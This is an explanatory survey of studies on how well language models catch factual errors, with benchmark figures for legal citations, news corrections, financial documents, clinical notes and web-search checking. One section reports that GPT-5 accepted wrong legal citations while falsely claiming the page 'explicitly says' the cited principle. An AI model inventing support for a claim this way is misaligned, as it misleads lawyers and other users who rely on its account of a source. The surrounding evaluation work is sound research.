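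Reasoning can help models remember facts, even though medium effort brought no improvement over low effort. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared answers with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped even on simple questions. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit of this filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. A little reasoning may therefore bring most of the gain, which would explain why Davidson and colleagues saw no improvement beyond low effort. Reasoning can also mislead models, whose answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

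### Last week's number one

Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart, to look for traces of the multi-verse state in commercial models. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. Some of the false claims named another song from the top ten, and others named the song that had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later.

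Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash found the second kind harder to reject, especially when the song came from a neighbouring week. In the researchers' statistical model, naming such a song cut the odds of a correct rejection by about 40%. GPT 5.4 made this mistake more often with songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, which is what we would expect if old facts survived an update. Gemini 3 Flash accepted songs from earlier and later weeks about equally often, which looks more like confusion between nearby dates.

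### Errors that two models share

Asking a model from another company may catch fewer such mistakes than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Davidson and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same claims. Both models accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, compared with about 7.5% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For share prices, on which each model was more than 90% accurate, both accepted the same false claim in 3.0% of cases, over three times the rate expected by chance. They also rejected the same correct claims more often than chance would predict.

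Part of this overlap probably arises because some records, such as the score of a little-reported game, are hard for any model. The two models need not have learned the same false score. Either way, a second model's approval is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall than GPT 5.4. But when the two disagreed about a correct claim, GPT 5.4 was right about 32% of the time, so always siding with the stronger model would often be a mistake.

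### Facts that a model has stored but cannot produce

Other experiments also suggest that models hold facts they cannot readily state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding Wikipedia text. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, the two models still failed to reliably answer questions on 26% to 34% of them. With reasoning, that fell to 11% or 12%.

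The models' recall depended on the order of the question. The Wikipedia article names the Scottish band Love and Money before Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form it, and most models were better at naming the bassist when given the band than at naming the band when given the bassist. GPT-5 could answer questions in the original order for 83% of the facts it had stored, and in the reverse order for 74%. When the researchers offered four possible answers, so that the models only had to recognise the right one, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

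But proofreading is harder than choosing from four answers, because a sentence in an article contains one name and no alternatives to compare it with.

When asked to judge a claim, a model may not use all the knowledge it has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models made 1,000 attempts at each question. For 9% of the questions, a score computed from a model's internal workings ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced that answer. The internal scores were also more accurate than any method based on the models' outputs.

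### Why another study found no gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about factual questions. They had models answer each question 128 times and rate every answer, then kept only the highly rated ones. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, this filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point and sometimes lowered it. On small sudoku puzzles, it raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

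Song and colleagues had expected this, because they think a model can answer a trivia question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking the answer adds almost nothing. The results on invented facts are evidence against that view as a general rule, since the models could verify many of these facts before they could state them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-2 models had encountered the facts in Natural Questions often enough for generation to catch up with verification. The accuracy figures fit this explanation badly. The largest model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, and a much smaller one 14%, so neither had come close to mastering the material. The explanation could still hold if the models had learned nearly every fact either thoroughly or not at all, but neither study tested that.

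The source of the wrong answers may explain more. In the basketball test, the researchers altered the correct score at random, so the wrong score was not especially plausible to the model. In *Mind the Gap*, the model wrote the wrong answers itself, so they were already plausible to it. That can remove the advantage of checking, as in the example of the two birthdays. Davidson and colleagues also define a version of the gap for a model's own answers, but they did not test it.

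An author's mistakes probably fall between these two cases, so a model is likely to be better at catching a mistyped digit than a common misconception.

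## Can a model tell whether a source supports a sentence?

A model given a source doesn't have to recall the facts, but it must still work out what a sentence claims and whether the source supports exactly that. Models are good at rejecting sources on the wrong subject, but they miss many mismatches when a source is on the right subject but makes a different point.

### From a sentence to a verdict

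*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides fact-checking into eight steps. Four of them matter most when the source is already at hand. The last sentence of the Tokyo passage can illustrate them: "The city had hosted the Summer Games once before, in 1964."

1. Split the sentence into claims. This one makes two: that Tokyo had hosted the Summer Games in 1964, and that it had not hosted them at any other time before.
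2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "The city" becomes "Tokyo", and "before" becomes "before 2021".
3. Find the relevant passage in the source.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it.

An article about the 1964 Games would support the first claim. It would also be on the right subject for the second, but wouldn't settle it unless it mentioned how often Tokyo had hosted the Games.

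A careless split into "Tokyo hosted the Summer Games in 1964" would lose the word "once", and the model would accept the whole sentence based on that article. This does no harm here, because the sentence is true. But after the same kind of split, the model would also accept the false statement that London had hosted the Games once before 2012, in 1948, even though London also hosted them in 1908.

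Rewriting a claim can also cause errors if it leaves out context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith commenting on government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. If the rewritten claim doesn't mention the podcast or electric vehicles, a checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care and wrongly call the claim false. Some systems let the model return no rewrite. For example, the instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) include the answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

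Many tests allow only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and count a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or leaves it open. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states that a true claim is unsupported if the document does not back it up. So a claim flagged by a checker that uses these two verdicts may still be true.

### When splitting helps

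Splitting a sentence into separate claims is not always worth the risk, because a claim can lose the qualifiers that make it correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing method reduces the core of this sentence to "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion into separate claims. A source that counts the overseas departments would then seem to contradict a correct figure.

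The study compared three methods of splitting a claim into pieces, including its own, with giving the model the whole claim and the evidence. With Qwen3.5-397B, the whole-claim check had an F1 of 86.2%, and the splitting methods ranged from 81.1% to 85.9%. With a smaller Qwen model, the whole-claim check led by at least four points. Splitting made the checks too strict, because the whole claim was rejected if any one piece was.

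These were mostly short claims. Splitting seems more useful when the text runs to several sentences. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a test on summaries of full-length news articles. A commercial model that read each summary whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while their own system, which combines three models and checks a summary in parts, caught 33. Their system was right on 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading one sentence at a time. A reasonable rule is to check a text sentence by sentence, without splitting the sentences themselves.

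### The right case at the wrong page

Lawyers depend heavily on checking claims against sources. American court opinions and legal briefs cite earlier cases for the rules they rely on, often down to the page. Software can look up whether a case exists, but it is harder to tell whether the case supports the point. Verma (2026) tested this in *Is this Citation on Point?* on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and several hundred from briefs, keeping only those offered as direct support for a legal rule.

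Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to answer whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. Verma treated the original citations as correct and planted errors at three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** an unrelated case replaces the cited one.
- **Medium:** another case cited earlier in the same opinion replaces it. The data on briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this.
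- **Hard:** the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

The test covered thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results on court opinions, in per cent. The last two columns show results from a stricter prompt.

| Model | Recall, easy | Recall, medium | Recall, hard | False-alarm rate | Recall, hard (stricter) | False-alarm rate (stricter) |
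|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |

Every model caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case, in both opinions and briefs. When only the page was wrong, the models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the errors in opinions and between 51.5% and 82.7% in briefs. Verma suggested that briefs may make narrower points, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but did not test this.

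Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but also caught the fewest wrong pages. GPT-4o had high recall on opinions but flagged more than a third of the valid citations. Reasoning helped more clearly, raising GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages by 11 points on opinions and 18 on briefs, with slightly fewer false alarms.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct verdicts, because a neighbouring page can also support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample of the citations without seeing the intended answers, and agreed with those answers 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs. That is too little disagreement to explain recall below 61%.

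### Invented support

The models' explanations show what went wrong. One paragraph quotes a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The principle is on page 364, but the altered citation points to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the text "explicitly says" something close to the principle, although no such words are on that page.

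About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed came with a similar assertion. In 92% of the misses where the paragraph quoted the case word for word, the quotation did not appear on the supplied page, which an ordinary text search would have shown.

GPT-5 may sometimes have relied on memorized text instead of the page it was given. When it accepted a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a well-known Supreme Court decision, its response said that the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement" was on that page. The phrase is in the opinion, but on a different page. If memorization is the cause, a source-based check can be least reliable for the sources that a model has memorized best.

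The stricter prompt told the models to confirm that quoted words appear on the page, and not to accept a page merely because the case is about the right topic. Every model's recall (the share of wrong pages it caught) rose, by 10 to 28 points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs, but false-alarm rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt makes models flag more pages without making them better at distinguishing wrong pages from right ones. This understates the improvement in some models. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. Verma's conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better, because its false-alarm rate rose by more than its recall.

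Suppose that 5 of the 100 citations in an opinion point to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort would catch about 3 of them and wrongly flag 12 valid citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about 4 and wrongly flag 19. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 2 and wrongly flag 4, or catch about 3 and wrongly flag 5 with the stricter prompt. A lawyer who looks up every flagged citation might well prefer the longer list, but every setting misses some errors, so the citations that a model accepts still need to be checked.

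*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests systems that can check citations in several steps. According to Verma, these systems too were weakest at catching wrong page numbers and misstatements of what a case holds.

### A shared test

Outside law, most researchers compare source-based checkers on a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced it and showed that a small model could match GPT-4 at checking claims against sources for a four-hundredth of the cost. To train the small model, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences read together. Removing one of the two sentences usually left the claim unsupported, which gave the model examples of documents that nearly support a claim but don't.

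LLM-AggreFact now combines 11 human-labeled sets of claims and documents and has 29,320 claims in its test portion. According to its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it tests whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement, not what the model knows without a document. Language models wrote nearly all the claims, so the scores may not carry over to text that people wrote.

Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 75.9%, according to the leaderboard figures in *HalluGuard* (2025). By November 2026 the best published score was 79.5%, less than four points higher. A system by Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells it, matched that score.

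Large general-purpose models do not score notably higher than other models. On a sample of 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev, the cheap model that returns only a probability, scored 73.3%. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 0.3 points. The sample seems harder than the full test, on which Jev scores 78.7%, so these figures do not show that GPT-6 Astra is worse than GPT-4o.

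The two models nearly tied, but they made different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims, compared with 23% for Jev. Based on the paper's totals, it also wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for Jev. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice when missed errors are the main concern, but someone who can check only a few flagged claims may prefer Jev, which costs 1/187 as much.

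Balanced accuracy also gives a poor idea of precision. In RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 sets, about 8% of the claims are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 91% of these but also flagged 15% of the supported claims, so only about a third of its flags were right. One of its component models, used alone, caught 79% and flagged 7% of the supported claims, so nearly half of its flags were right. The full system still has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.8% against 85.8%.

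### When the answer key is wrong

Scores have stalled near 80% partly because some of the human labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four models judge 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. People then rechecked examples where a model disagreed with the label and other models found its reasoning sound. Of the 344 examples they rechecked, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on only 68.

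At least 6.7% of the examples were mislabelled and 9.1% had no clear answer. In one ambiguous case, the label depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others were ambiguous because the claim rounded a number or because a phrase had two meanings. The researchers had filtered out many vague claims and balanced the sample, so these percentages do not describe the original test sets.

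Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the macro F1 of OpenAI's o1 (the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) from 72.7% to 85.4%, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high, because the method checked labels only where a model had disagreed with them, so a wrong label that the models agreed with would have stayed.

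The corrections also cast doubt on some comparisons between systems. They reduced the number of unsupported examples in the sample of news summaries from 47 to 21. Hobbs and Hinson report their largest lead on test items from the same source, so it is hard to know how many of the extra errors their system caught were real. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* attributes most failures on its own test sets to labelling problems, and warns that differences of less than five points may mean nothing. The five best published systems on LLM-AggreFact are within about one point of each other.

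Better labels take a lot of human work. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two people judged each sample, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority.

But checkers also wrongly flag some claims whose labels are reliable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit in which two people labelled claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic checker. Where the two people agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

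### What a source cannot settle

Giving a model a source removes most of its need to recall the fact. In the experiment by Niwa and colleagues, a small model given the deciding passage performed almost as well as a much stronger one. But a model still needs background knowledge to interpret the passage, as the Manchester United example shows, and what it recalls about a source can interfere with its reading of the text.

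A source-based check also cannot show that the source is right. A schedule printed in 2019 gives July and August 2020 as the dates of the Tokyo Olympics. A model that compares the Tokyo passage with this schedule should accept the first sentence, even though it is false. If the author had correctly written 2021, the model should report a contradiction. To catch the error, the model needs a later source, which someone has to supply or the model has to find.

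## How many errors does a model find in a document without looking anything up?

A model that checks a document from memory misses many errors. In a recent test on newspaper articles, GPT-5.4 found 39% of the planted errors, and it scored far lower on mistakes the newspaper had actually printed. Models do best when something nearby in the text reveals the error and worst when the error is a plausible name, date or figure.

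### Errors that a newspaper printed

Iwamoto and colleagues at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei sorted 234 corrections that its newspaper ran between 2020 and 2023 by type of error. They then inserted errors of the most common types into news articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words. The last column of this table shows the model's scores on articles from Wikinews, a free news site.

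| Kind of error | Corrections | Example (printed → corrected) | GPT-5.4's F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | Washington State → Oregon State | 43.7% |
| Whole phrase | 30 | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte" → "criticised KPMG" | not tested |
| Wrong number of similar size | 29 | capital of 30 million yen → 35 million | 37.3% |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 → June 2021 | 34.0% |
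| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | 本田 → 本多 (both read "Honda") | 40.8% |
| Related term | 18 | sales → operating profit | not tested |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons → 20,000 tons | 70.2% |
| Opposite | 14 | youth employment → youth unemployment | 41.2% |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | per barrel → per gallon | 57.1% |
| Other word | 9 | "proposed" → "expected to propose" | not tested |
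| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st" → "November 1st" | not tested |

People and language models make different mistakes. The researchers also sorted 620 false answers from language models, and only one contained a wrong character, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit. These three kinds of error account for 21% of the newspaper's corrections, so a test built from models' own errors would include few of them.

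The main test used Nikkei articles from December 2020. A program altered a name, number or other word in 1,100 texts and left another 100 unchanged. GPT-5.4 was given six worked examples and then marked suspected errors. It found 38.8% of the errors (recall), and 78.7% of its marks were correct (precision), giving an F1 score of 52.0%. Two much smaller models had F1 scores of 10.9% and 14.7%, which rose to 36.2% and 30.8% after training on thousands of planted errors.

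When GPT-5.4 had to copy out the faulty sentences instead of marking the faulty words, its recall rose to 46.1% but its precision fell to 41.7%.

Even the higher precision depends on how common errors were in the test, where 92% of the texts had an altered word. Assuming one error per altered text, GPT-5.4 correctly flagged about 430 errors and raised about 115 false alarms, roughly one for every ten texts. If only one article in 100 contained an error, the same rates would produce about four correct flags and nearly 100 false alarms per 1,000 articles.

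### What only the reporter knew

The researchers also labelled the planted errors by what it would take to notice them:

- **Visible from context:** a company's stores "decreased" from 306 to 693.
- **Needs world knowledge:** an article names Obama instead of Trump as the president whose longtime private banker left Deutsche Bank.
- **Hard even with world knowledge:** a research firm's comparison of Pfizer products in the EU and the US gives 31% instead of 24%.

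GPT-5.4 scored highest on errors visible from context and much lower on errors that need world knowledge, which made up most of the test. Errors in units and digits were an exception. If an article gave the record human body weight as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms, a model could catch the mistake without knowing the record.

On 147 real corrections that change a single word or number, GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 16.9%. Iwamoto and colleagues report only F1 for this test, but a score that low would mean recall of about 9% if precision had stayed at 78.7%, or precision of about 11% if recall had stayed at 38.8%.

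Part of the drop probably comes from the mix of errors. Wrong digits and units, which GPT-5.4 catches best, account for only 26 of the 234 corrections, while names, dates and numbers of similar size account for 110. Many of these errors also involve facts that few people outside the story would know. A reader has no reason to doubt that a firm's capital is 30 million yen, and only someone with the manager's business card may know which "Honda" is right. The researchers suggest that missing background knowledge explains some of the gap, but they did not label the real corrections by difficulty, so it is unknown how much.

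The real errors were also noticed only after publication, when the newspaper's editors had presumably already removed most of the obvious mistakes. The 16.9% is therefore a better guide to what a model adds after a careful editor than to how it would do on a rough draft. Even that figure may be too high for a newsroom, because the articles are from 2020 to 2023 and GPT-5.4's training text probably covered many of the events. A newsroom would need to check articles about new events that aren't in any model's training text.

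### Financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* introduced FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. That is about four per document, close to the 3.7 that the researchers counted in a sample of 50 real ones. Its main results are for GPT-4o and the Qwen3 models, which much stronger models have since replaced, but it is one of the few tests that also measured people, with two second-year finance students checking 100 of the documents.

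| Type of error | GPT-4o's recall | Students' recall | GPT-4o's precision | Students' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 78.8% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 83.3% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52.4% | 44.7% | 43.2% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning, such as two figures that disagree | 57.4% | 44.0% | 28.4% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors of all three types than the students did, but its precision was only about a third to half of theirs. In a typical document, it would find nearly three of the four errors and raise four or five false alarms.

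Some of those false alarms pointed to real errors. A flag counted as correct only if it named the right type of error, and GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, it flagged a waste plant's capacity given in "square meters per day" but called it a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. But the test may overstate GPT-4o's recall, because GPT-4o wrote the errors and helped filter them before five experts reviewed the results. Professional auditors might also find more errors than the two students did.

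The newer GPT-5 found half of the 198 errors in a set of 56 English documents, and 57% of the errors it reported were real. This result can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's because the documents differ too much.

### Length and position

Scores fell sharply on longer documents. The best F1 of any model was 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, but 16.7% on company bylaws and 9.5% on bond prospectuses.

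Errors are much rarer per word in the long documents, and this could explain the whole drop, so the drop does not prove that the models read long documents less well. The 24 longest documents average about 71,500 words and 3.5 errors each, compared with about 4,500 words and 4.2 errors in the main set. If GPT-4o had the same recall and the same rate of false alarms per word as in the main set, it would find two or three errors in each long document and raise about 70 false alarms, for an F1 of about 6%.

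The effect of splitting a document into parts depended on how many types of error the researchers asked for at once. When they asked Qwen models for all types together, splitting raised average recall from 28% to 38% but cut precision from 37% to 15%. When they asked for one type at a time, splitting lowered recall and raised precision.

Scores by error position are better evidence that models read some parts of a document less well. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7% on errors at the beginning of a document, 13.1% on those in the middle and 20.6% on those at the end. Most of the models did worst in the middle, though GPT-3.5 Turbo did best there.

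### Two statements that cannot both be true

A contradiction should suit a memory-only check, since the evidence is already on the page. These are GPT-4o's results on some of the planted errors in FinED-Bench:

| Planted error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible date, such as 31 April | 91% | 43% |
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
| Dates that contradict each other | 80% | 39% |
| Statements that contradict each other | 68% | 32% |
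| Figures that disagree | 60% | 9% |
| Clauses that conflict | 43% | 57% |
| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% |

GPT-4o detected most contradictory dates, such as a tender's bid opening set for the day before the submission deadline. But when it flagged figures as inconsistent, it was right only one time in ten, and it missed most wrong calculations.

Contradictions were among the easier errors to find in the Nikkei articles but among the harder ones in FinED-Bench. A likely reason is the distance between the conflicting statements. In the example about the stores, both numbers are in the same sentence as "decreased". FinED-Bench was designed to combine paragraphs from far apart in a document, so a growth rate near the start might conflict with a table near the end.

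Training on other documents with planted errors raised Qwen3-14B's F1 on contradictory dates from 46% to 67% and on contradictory statements from 29% to 51%.

### Clinical notes and two doctors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error in a diagnosis, treatment or similar decision. Most come from medical exam questions, and their errors are wrong answers written into the case. The others are real notes from hospitals in Washington State. Medical students planted the errors in these notes and had to make each one contradict at least two other parts of the note, so the notes also test whether a model can find contradictions.

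Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 test notes without seeing the answers. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) tested newer models on the full set. The table shows how often each correctly judged whether a note contained an error. About half of the notes contain an error, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Checker | Exam-based notes | Hospital notes | All notes |
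|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |

With the standard prompt, every model scored below both doctors overall. GPT-5 did little better than chance on the hospital notes, although each error contradicted something else in the same note. These models date from 2025.

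Many wrong verdicts were false alarms. The older o1-preview caught about 95% of the errors, more than either doctor, but it also flagged about 62% of the correct notes, judging from the totals that Ben Abacha and colleagues report. At those rates, if one note in 20 contained an error, fewer than one in 12 of its flags would be right.

With the improved prompt, GPT-5 flagged far fewer correct notes but missed slightly more errors. Myles and colleagues produced the prompt by having a model study the mistakes made on practice notes and rewrite the instructions. Under the new instructions, the model should correct only what is clearly wrong and accept any reasonable treatment, even if another would also work. The prompt also includes some medical information, such as which bacterium usually causes a certain heart infection. It was developed on exam-based notes but helped even more on the hospital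 notes, so the improvement was not limited to the practice material.

Other changes to the prompt's wording reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model on 300 MEDEC texts with two prompts, one of which also asked whether the text was complete. Adding that question raised recall from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set the flagging threshold so that each prompt wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, both prompts caught the same share of errors, about half.

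### A right verdict in the wrong place

A model can correctly flag a text as containing an error but mark the wrong words. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,001 answers from AskScience, a science forum on Reddit. A language model altered each answer by reversing a statement or swapping a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA", and people checked that the result was false but plausible.

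When GPT-4o judged answers one at a time, it was right 67% of the time. It did no better with the true and false versions side by side, picking out the false one 60% of the time. It located a swapped term only 47% of the time. When shown the location, it supplied the original term 28% of the time, though the scoring did not accept synonyms.

Across nine models, 61% of the locations that the models marked wrongly were unrelated to the real error. The models often marked a technical term or a name that stood out in the answer. All nine are now old, but the result is a reason to read a model's explanation as well as its verdict, because a flag on "RNA" is useless if the mistake is in the next sentence.

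Models can also identify the right sentence without being able to determine whether it is correct. Zhang and Beheshti examined pairs of clinical notes in which a model had flagged both the correct version and the version with the error. On one of the test sets, the models had cited the altered sentence in the version with the error in about 70% of these cases. The two results are compatible because the planted error in a clinical note is usually the diagnosis or the treatment, which is an obvious place to check.

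### What the text leaves out

A text can mislead without making a false claim, for instance if a clinical note omits an allergy. Language models are much worse at noticing such omissions than false statements.

AbsenceBench, a test from 2025, gives a model an original document and an edited copy. Fox and colleagues report that models identified inserted text with an F1 score of 86% to 99.5%, depending on the subject, but scored 56.9% lower on average when identifying deleted text. The test's creators attribute the lower scores to the way language models relate the words in a text to one another, since a deletion leaves no word to relate. Marking each deletion with a placeholder helped, but this requires already knowing where the deletions are.

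Fox and colleagues tested automatic checks of notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. Their company runs such checks. The checking model had the transcript, so this source-based check was easier than working from memory. Each pair of notes contained a sound note and one with a fact removed, added or altered. Guessing would identify the faulty note in 50% of pairs. Eight versions of the check scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed.

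A user has one note and no sound twin to compare it with. On single notes, the results depended on how the researchers posed the task:

| Task given to the model | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is the note accurate and complete? (yes or no, eight votes) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness (eight votes) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
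| List the facts and check each, all in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing the facts lets the model check whether each one is present instead of searching for a gap. This worked better than asking an open question, but even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. That method also let the model reason before answering, which the open questions did not, so the list may not account for all of the improvement. Both listing methods failed to catch an omission when the note had mentioned the fact twice and only one mention was removed.

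People may not share models' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as wrong statements.

Without a transcript, a model can notice an omission only if the text has a visible gap or lacks something that such documents usually contain. In FinED-Bench, GPT-4o found 74% of the places where a number was missing, as in "the area is square meters". It found 49% of the places where a usual item was missing, such as the change in a price since the previous week, and only 19% of its flags for this second kind of omission were correct.

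### News from after the training cutoff

A model can also flag a true statement as an error because the event is too recent to appear in its training text. For example, a model whose training ended before the Tokyo Olympics were postponed would probably flag 2021 as the year they were held, although it is correct.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* describes a similar case. A Chinese report said that the company Xiangyuan Culture and Tourism had recently released its annual report for 2024 and its first-quarter report for 2025. GPT-4o flagged "2025" as an impossible date, although the researchers ran the test in May 2025. The likely reason is that all the documents were newer than the models' training text, though the study describes the mistake only as oversensitivity. More than half of GPT-4o's flags for impossible dates were wrong, but the study does not count how many of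 these errors had this cause.

The knowledge needed to check a text can also go out of date, even when the text mentions no dates. Clinicians who reviewed the Arabic notes in the test by Ma and colleagues found problems in about 12% of them, including outdated procedures. Similarly, a model trained on older medical texts could incorrectly flag a note that follows current practice.

A model checking from memory may flag a recent event only because the event happened after its training data ends. Telling the model today's date removes its reason for calling 2025 impossible, but it still can't tell from memory whether the company released the report.

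## What changes when the model can search the web?

With web search, a model could look for the company's announcement instead of guessing whether the report exists. Search also lets models catch errors about facts they never learned. In one experiment, GPT-5 checked 31 of Wikipedia's best articles and found at least one real error in 28 of them. But search also introduces new errors, because models sometimes reject true claims after finding the wrong pages or no pages at all.

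### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a model has to check whether Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in July and August 2020. A search-assisted check has four steps:

1. The model turns the claim into search queries. "Tokyo Olympics July August 2020" would find many pages that repeat the original schedule, so the model also needs a query that looks for evidence against the claim, such as "Tokyo Olympics postponed".
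2. It chooses which results to read and trust. A news report on the opening ceremony is better evidence than a ticket guide from 2019.
3. It weighs sources that disagree. Here the later source is right, because the earlier one describes a plan.
4. It gives a verdict, or searches again if the evidence does not settle the claim.

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a program that checks claims against web search results. It writes five different queries for each claim, partly to find evidence against the claim, according to Sprawdzam To's Polish report on the program, *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026). The program takes the first ten results for each query, splits the pages into passages and uses a language model to judge whether the passages support the claim.

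The choice of sources made a large difference on existing test sets. Using only mainstream news raised the program's macro F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant pages raised it by 14.7%, and applying both filters raised it by 19.1%. But a filter can also hide the best evidence. Sprawdzam To points out that a journalist who limits the search to a few news sites will miss an official statement that none of them has reported yet.

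When sources conflict, RealTiCheck accepts a claim if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. Arya and colleagues found that a simple majority often worked worse than a different threshold. With this method, ten websites that copied the same press release can count as ten sources, even though they aren't independent.

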